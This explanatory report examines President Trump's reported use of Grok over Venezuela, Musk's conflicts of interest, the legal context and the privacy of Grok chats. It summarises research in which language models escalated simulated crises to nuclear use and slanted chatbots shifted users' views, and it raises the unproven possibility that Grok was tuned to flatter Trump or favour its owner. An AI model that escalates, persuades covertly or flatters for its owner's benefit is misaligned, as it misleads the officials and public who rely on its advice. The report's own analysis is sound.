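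In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. At each turn, a model could choose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated conflicts to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the study did not test Grok.

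The concern also applies to more recent models. In a study published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Payne designed the scenarios as severe confrontations between nuclear powers, so the figure doesn't predict what a model would advise in a milder dispute.

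A benchmark from CSIS, a Washington research institute, is closer to everyday policy work. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts and asked them to choose between more and less forceful or cooperative responses. Some models were much more likely than others to recommend escalation, and the models tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. An official could therefore get different advice by switching chatbots or changing the country named in the question.

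Even a single model can give inconsistent advice. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked five models to respond in their own words to a military crisis. They found that each model's responses differed substantially in meaning, not just in wording.

None of these four studies included Grok. Its rivals' results are a reason to test Grok before using it for such work, but they can't show whether it is more aggressive or less consistent than those rivals. Grok's scores for factual knowledge can't show this either, because a model could know every fact about Venezuela's armed forces and still recommend attacking too readily.

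Trump reportedly asked for a prediction, whereas the simulated leaders had to choose what to do. Even a simulation using the same version he used would show how it behaves across many scripted scenarios, not whether a single reply was sound.

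## Does Musk's position create a conflict of interest?

Musk has a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because his companies earn billions of dollars from a government whose president was asking his chatbot questions. The main US conflict-of-interest statute almost certainly doesn't apply, because Musk had left his government post months before the Oval Office meeting. No public evidence shows that his interests affected Grok's answer or Trump's decision.

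Raskin and Garcia's suspicion about "an unelected oligarch" and his "AI-generated alter ego" depends on several linked claims all being true.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Musk gains or loses from government decisions | Strong |
| Musk can shape Grok's answers | Strong in general; nothing connects him to the answer about Maduro |
| Trump relies on Grok's answers | Weak: one reported session, and officials' accounts of his admiration |
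| Musk influences policy through Grok | Unproven |

The claim about reliance needs the most support. The passage Goddard quotes from TIME's profile describes Trump as "increasingly in thrall to the tech executives courting him". That is a reporter's judgment about executives, and a president can be impressed by Musk without acting on Grok's answers. "Alter ego" also overstates the likeness between Musk and a chatbot whose public answers have often contradicted him.

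Musk's ownership raises the separate danger that Trump's question might not stay secret, even if Grok's answer was perfectly fair.

### What Musk has at stake in Washington

SpaceX had received about $3.3 billion from unclassified federal prime contracts (those it holds directly with the government) over the previous year, according to Defense One's *Ethics concerns surround Musk's dual role as defense CEO, federal employee* (2025). The figure excludes classified work, so the total was probably higher. xAI's Pentagon contract is much smaller, at up to $200 million.

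Grok's civilian business brings in even less. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI*, a letter from the consumer advocacy group to the White House budget office, objects to a purchasing agreement that made Grok available to every federal agency. The General Services Administration announced a price of 42 cents per agency for 18 months. Like competitors that made similar offers, xAI was presumably hoping that officials would become regular users and their agencies would pay more later.

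The largest decision Musk may now need from the government is about a merger. In *Musk*, an article in a newsletter openly critical of him, Ecarma (2026) reports that SpaceX is moving to acquire Tesla, his electric car company, in what would be the most expensive merger in history. An X user quoted in the article put Tesla's market value at $1.6 trillion, about 8,000 times the maximum value of xAI's Pentagon contract. The merger plans became public after December 2025, so they can't explain anything Grok told Trump that month, but they give Musk a strong reason to want the administration's goodwill now.

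Raskin and Garcia worry that Grok might push Trump toward Musk's opinions. But xAI also had a commercial motive to please Trump, which would favor flattery over a political agenda. In December, xAI did not yet have its deal for classified military systems, so a chatbot that impressed the president was useful to the company whatever its answers were about. Nobody has shown that the session helped xAI win the deal, or that anyone tuned Grok to please Trump.

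### Money and access in 2026

Musk has spent $764 million backing Republicans since 2024, by Ecarma's count, including $474 million on the 2026 midterms. After Republicans lost both houses of Congress, Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much, and that he was not "MAGA" if the word meant blind adherence to Republican policies. He also said his goal had been a balance of power in Washington.

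Musk's spending did not get him the result he wanted from voters. But Trump still called him a friend with "very good intentions" and noted that Musk had traveled with him to a summit in China that month. In November Trump offered him a preemptive pardon, which Musk said he didn't need because he had committed no crimes.

Musk was also among the AI executives at the White House on 29 September, and a photograph published with Cortellessa's article shows him there beside Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of TIME's reporting, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a "constitution" under which the industry would police itself. Trump also plans an "SI Force" (SI stands for superintelligence), in which industry leaders would advise him on government policy. It is unclear whether Musk will be a member.

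Days before TIME's profile appeared, the Pentagon announced that Musk would lead a study of battlefield technology with Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. According to Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, the two men are to examine how the military uses and could use advanced technology. Both run companies that sell such technology to the Pentagon, so they could benefit directly if the study recommends buying more of it.

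The government has openly asked two suppliers what it should do with products like theirs. This is a much clearer conflict than anything in the Grok session, where finding one requires a theory about hidden instructions or a president's trust in a machine. It is reasonable to ask suppliers, since people who build weapons software know things that generals don't. The usual protection is for the advisers to disclose their interests and stay out of recommendations about their own products.

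### The Tesla figures and the tie to China

House Judiciary Committee Democrats say Musk has "significant business interests in China" and cite a Newsweek article reporting that China supplied $4.7 billion of Tesla's revenue between April and June 2026, about 17% of the total. S&P Global puts Tesla's revenue for that quarter at $28.24 billion, which makes China's share 16.6%, consistent with Newsweek's figure.

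The claim that China accounted for "more than half" of Tesla's deliveries in 2025 is true only if it refers to where the cars were built. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla's Shanghai plant powers 52% of automaker's global 2025 deliveries* (2026) reports that the factory delivered about 851,000 vehicles. According to Just Auto, Tesla sold 625,698 of these in China and exported the other 226,034. Bloomberg's *Tesla Loses EV Crown to BYD After Second Annual Sales Drop* (2026) puts worldwide deliveries at 1.64 million, so about 38% went to buyers in China.

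Tesla's dependence on its Chinese customers is therefore smaller than the letter's footnote suggests, and shrinking. Electrek's *Tesla China sales are crashing as exports surge* (2026) reports that sales inside China fell 9% in the first half of 2026, while exports more than doubled to 49% of the Chinese factory's output. Tesla still depends on that factory as much as ever. If Chinese drivers boycotted Tesla, it would lose one market, but if the authorities obstructed the factory, it could also run short of cars in Europe, Canada and much of Asia. The 52% figure is therefore arguably the better measure of Beijing's leverage over Musk.

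The tie is also awkward for Musk's American businesses. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that Tesla executives had been told to prepare to separate the China business ahead of a merger with SpaceX, a major defense contractor. *Tesla denies report of considering selling China business* (Ma and Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that Musk called the report "Absurdly fake news" and that Tesla's Chinese arm also denied it.

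#### Which way would the tie push?

Musk's China tie is poor evidence that he slanted this answer. Grok reportedly predicted celebrations, but if Musk had wanted to please Beijing, Maduro's ally, he would have had it warn Trump that Venezuelans might resist. The Democrats raise the China tie in their argument about security.

Another of Musk's interests would have pointed the other way. In August 2024 Maduro blocked X in Venezuela for ten days after accusing Musk of inciting hatred. Musk had called Maduro's claimed election victory a fraud, and the two men had publicly challenged each other to a fight. Musk therefore had some personal and business reasons to welcome Maduro's fall. That history would have been more relevant to the claim about slanted advice than Tesla's sales, but it wouldn't show that Musk influenced the answer.

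The China tie matters more for secrecy because Beijing would have valued advance notice of an attack on its ally. The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Is Running Out of Road in China* (2025) reported in July that Musk's break with Trump was limiting his value to Beijing, which suggests his access to the president had been part of that value. By December he was back in the Oval Office. There is no evidence that he or anyone at xAI passed information about Venezuela to China.

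### Who could have read the question

If Trump used the consumer version of Grok, xAI received what he typed under terms written for the general public. The 2025 consumer terms gave xAI a perpetual license to use, copy and store users' input. xAI's privacy policy let it train models on conversations unless the user opted out. The company also told users that authorized staff might review conversations, for example when investigating a security incident.

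Grok also offered a private mode that kept conversations out of the user's history. xAI said it deleted these chats within 30 days, except any it needed to keep for legal or safety reasons. Private mode would have reduced the risk of a leak, but if someone used it in December, the record that Raskin and Garcia want may have been deleted long before they asked for it.

In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google and other search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Users who pressed the "share" button to send a chat to someone else could easily misjudge who would see it, because the button created a public web page that search engines could find. Some of the conversations contained personal details or passwords, and in one, Grok provided a plan for assassinating Musk.

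Nobody had broken into xAI's systems, and a chat that a user never shared would not have appeared, so the episode isn't evidence that Trump's conversation was exposed. But xAI released a feature whose consequences many users did not understand, which is a good reason to keep official questions off the consumer product.

A contract for Grok Gov could impose much stricter limits on storage, training and staff access. In a letter to Hegseth published in February 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether X or any third party would be able to see the Pentagon's prompts, outputs and logs (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). He also asked how the department would deal with the acquisition of xAI by SpaceX, one of its contractors. If SpaceX could read Pentagon officials' questions to Grok about a future purchase, it would know more than its competitors about what the officials wanted.

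Musk was in the Oval Office and heard the question, so he didn't need a log to learn of it. The Wall Street Journal had reported a year earlier that he held a top-secret clearance, so he was not an obvious security risk by the government's standards. But a clearance does not entitle its holder to every secret, and there is no public sign that Musk's work required him to know about plans for Venezuela.

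The chatbot added to the danger by creating a written record that other people might read. An employee or hacker who found a question about capturing Maduro, under an account connected with the president, could have sold the information or warned Caracas. They could also have bet on Maduro's fall, as prosecutors say a US soldier did. The risk was real but probably modest, because someone would have had to find one conversation among millions within a few weeks.

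### What conflict-of-interest law covers

The main federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take a personal and substantial part in certain government matters that affect his own finances. It also applies to special government employees, who work for the government temporarily. The Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Conflict of Interest Statues* reproduces the definition, which covers someone whom the government retains for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay.

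Musk was in this category while he worked on the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025. House Judiciary Democrats argued in an earlier letter that his federal contracts and subsidies put him in conflict with section 208, and that his interests were too large for him to qualify for an exemption. Raskin co-wrote that letter, so he had already made a version of this argument when the statute plainly applied.

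Even then the restriction offered little protection, because a supervising official can waive it in writing, as Public Citizen explains. For Musk, that official would have been Trump. To grant a waiver to a member of an advisory committee, the official must find that the need for the person's services outweighs the conflict. The test is stricter for other temporary employees, because the official must find that the financial interest is too small to affect the person's integrity in the job.

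After Musk left, his legal position changed. The Congressional Research Service (2018) distinguishes full-time appointees and formally appointed temporary advisers from informal advisers whom a president consults. To be an employee, a person must have an appointment, perform a federal function and work under an official's supervision. A friend who brings a chatbot to the Oval Office does not meet any of these conditions just by answering the president's questions, and the chatbot cannot hold an appointment because it is a product.

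Section 208 does not cover Trump either, because Congress excluded the president from its definition of an employee. The statute also applies to "particular" matters, such as a contract or a lawsuit, and seldom to broad policy, so it would be hard to apply to a decision to capture a foreign leader even if Musk had still held his post.

| Situation | Does section 208 apply? |
|---|---|
| Musk working as a special government employee in 2025 | Yes, unless he had a waiver |
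| Musk visiting Trump informally in December 2025 | No |
| Trump consulting Grok | No; the statute excludes the president |
| Musk leading the Pentagon study | Only if his role makes him a government employee |

Procurement rules may address the problem more directly. Agencies are supposed to watch for organizational conflicts of interest, which arise when a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. The usual example is a consulting firm that helps an agency choose between suppliers, one of which the firm owns. The same concern would apply if an agency asked Grok to compare a SpaceX bid with a competitor's. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as a contractor's advice appears to be untested.

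The Federal Advisory Committee Act could apply to the SI Force. It requires many groups that advise the government to have balanced membership and to open their meetings and records to the public. It applies to committees, so it would not cover one man's visit.

Raskin and Garcia therefore based their demand on the Presidential Records Act, and they don't accuse Musk of a crime. Their complaint about "unaccountable third parties" is strongest on this point, because the law requires a junior official with shares in SpaceX to stay out of decisions about its contracts but places no similar limit on SpaceX's owner when the president uses his product for advice.

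### Do slanted chatbots change people's judgments?

For Musk to influence policy through Grok, a biased answer must also be able to change a reader's mind. Several experiments suggest that biased answers can shift readers' views moderately.

The closest parallel to an official's work is *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. In one task, participants formed opinions on little-known political topics. In another, they acted as a city's mayor and divided money among public safety, education, welfare and veterans' services, talking to the chatbot before finalizing the budget. People who had a partisan chatbot moved toward its position on both tasks, even when their own party was on the other side. Participants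 who said they knew more about AI shifted somewhat less, but the relationship was weak.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Yujin Potter and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots can shift voters' preferences even without being instructed to persuade. In the study, 935 registered voters discussed the policies of Trump and Joe Biden with one of three chatbots, all of which leaned toward Biden. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after the conversations. The chatbots' slant came from their ordinary training, so the result is relevant to an owner whose chatbot favors him even though nobody told it to.

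In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues instructed chatbots to argue for a candidate. 2,306 Americans rated the 2024 candidates on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, while the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him.

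The largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested how a developer could increase the effect. Its experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Post-training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models made many factual claims and tended to be less accurate. Like any developer, xAI can use both post-training and instructions this way.

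These are averages for ordinary people, many of whom had little stake in the answer. A president has intelligence briefings, advisers who disagree with one another and, in Trump's case, firm opinions, so he might shift less than a volunteer in an experiment. But he might shift more on a subject he knows little about, because newly formed opinions are easier to change.

Suppose a president orders a raid if his support for it is above 50 on a 100-point scale. A chatbot's answer that adds four points changes the decision only if he started between 46 and 50. A slanted chatbot would therefore have no effect on most individual decisions, but over hundreds of decisions by many officials it would change some, and nobody could easily tell which.

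### Would a human adviser be any different?

Presidents have always taken advice from people with something to gain, such as generals who want larger budgets, donors who want favors, and friends from business who want contracts. It would be unreasonable to demand that Trump consult only people with nothing to gain, and applying that standard only to chatbots would need some justification.

One reason for concern is that people usually adjust for an interest they can see, and Musk's is harder to see in Grok's answers. When Musk tells Trump that the government should buy more rockets, Trump knows Musk has a stake in the sale. The same advice from Grok may seem neutral and well informed. An official who remembers who owns Grok still can't tell, even by asking it, which answers, if any, the ownership has affected.

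A chatbot is at least easier to check than a human adviser, because testers can ask it the same question fifty times, but this helps little unless someone does the checking.

Musk's defenders can also point out that if Trump had used ChatGPT instead, he would still have been consulting the product of a company with a great deal to gain from his decisions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all sold AI to the US government, and each would benefit from lighter regulation or a larger contract. Raskin and Garcia partly accept this point, since they asked Trump to preserve chats with competing chatbots too.

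Other chatbot makers have conflicts of interest too, but Musk's is considerably greater. He personally controls Grok, has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on politics, and is a friend of the president. In Finke and Casper's tests, Grok also favored its maker more than the six other companies' models favored theirs. Grok therefore warrants extra caution, especially on questions about Musk's companies, such as whether to approve the merger with Tesla, but the other chatbots' answers need checking too. Comparing Grok's answers with theirs would reveal a bias specific to one owner, but not one shared by the whole industry.

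The strongest objection to the Democrats' theory is that Musk did not need to influence Trump covertly through Grok at the December meeting. He was in the Oval Office for the session, so if he wanted Trump to capture Maduro, he could have said so. To manipulate Grok beforehand, he would have had to predict the question, and the manipulation would have left traces at xAI that an investigator might find.

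That argument is less convincing for the many officials who use Grok when Musk isn't present. He can't advise every analyst at the Treasury or the health department in person, but Grok is available at both. Those officials also work on narrow questions about a particular company or rule, where a slight preference for Musk's interests could affect the outcome without anyone outside the office knowing.
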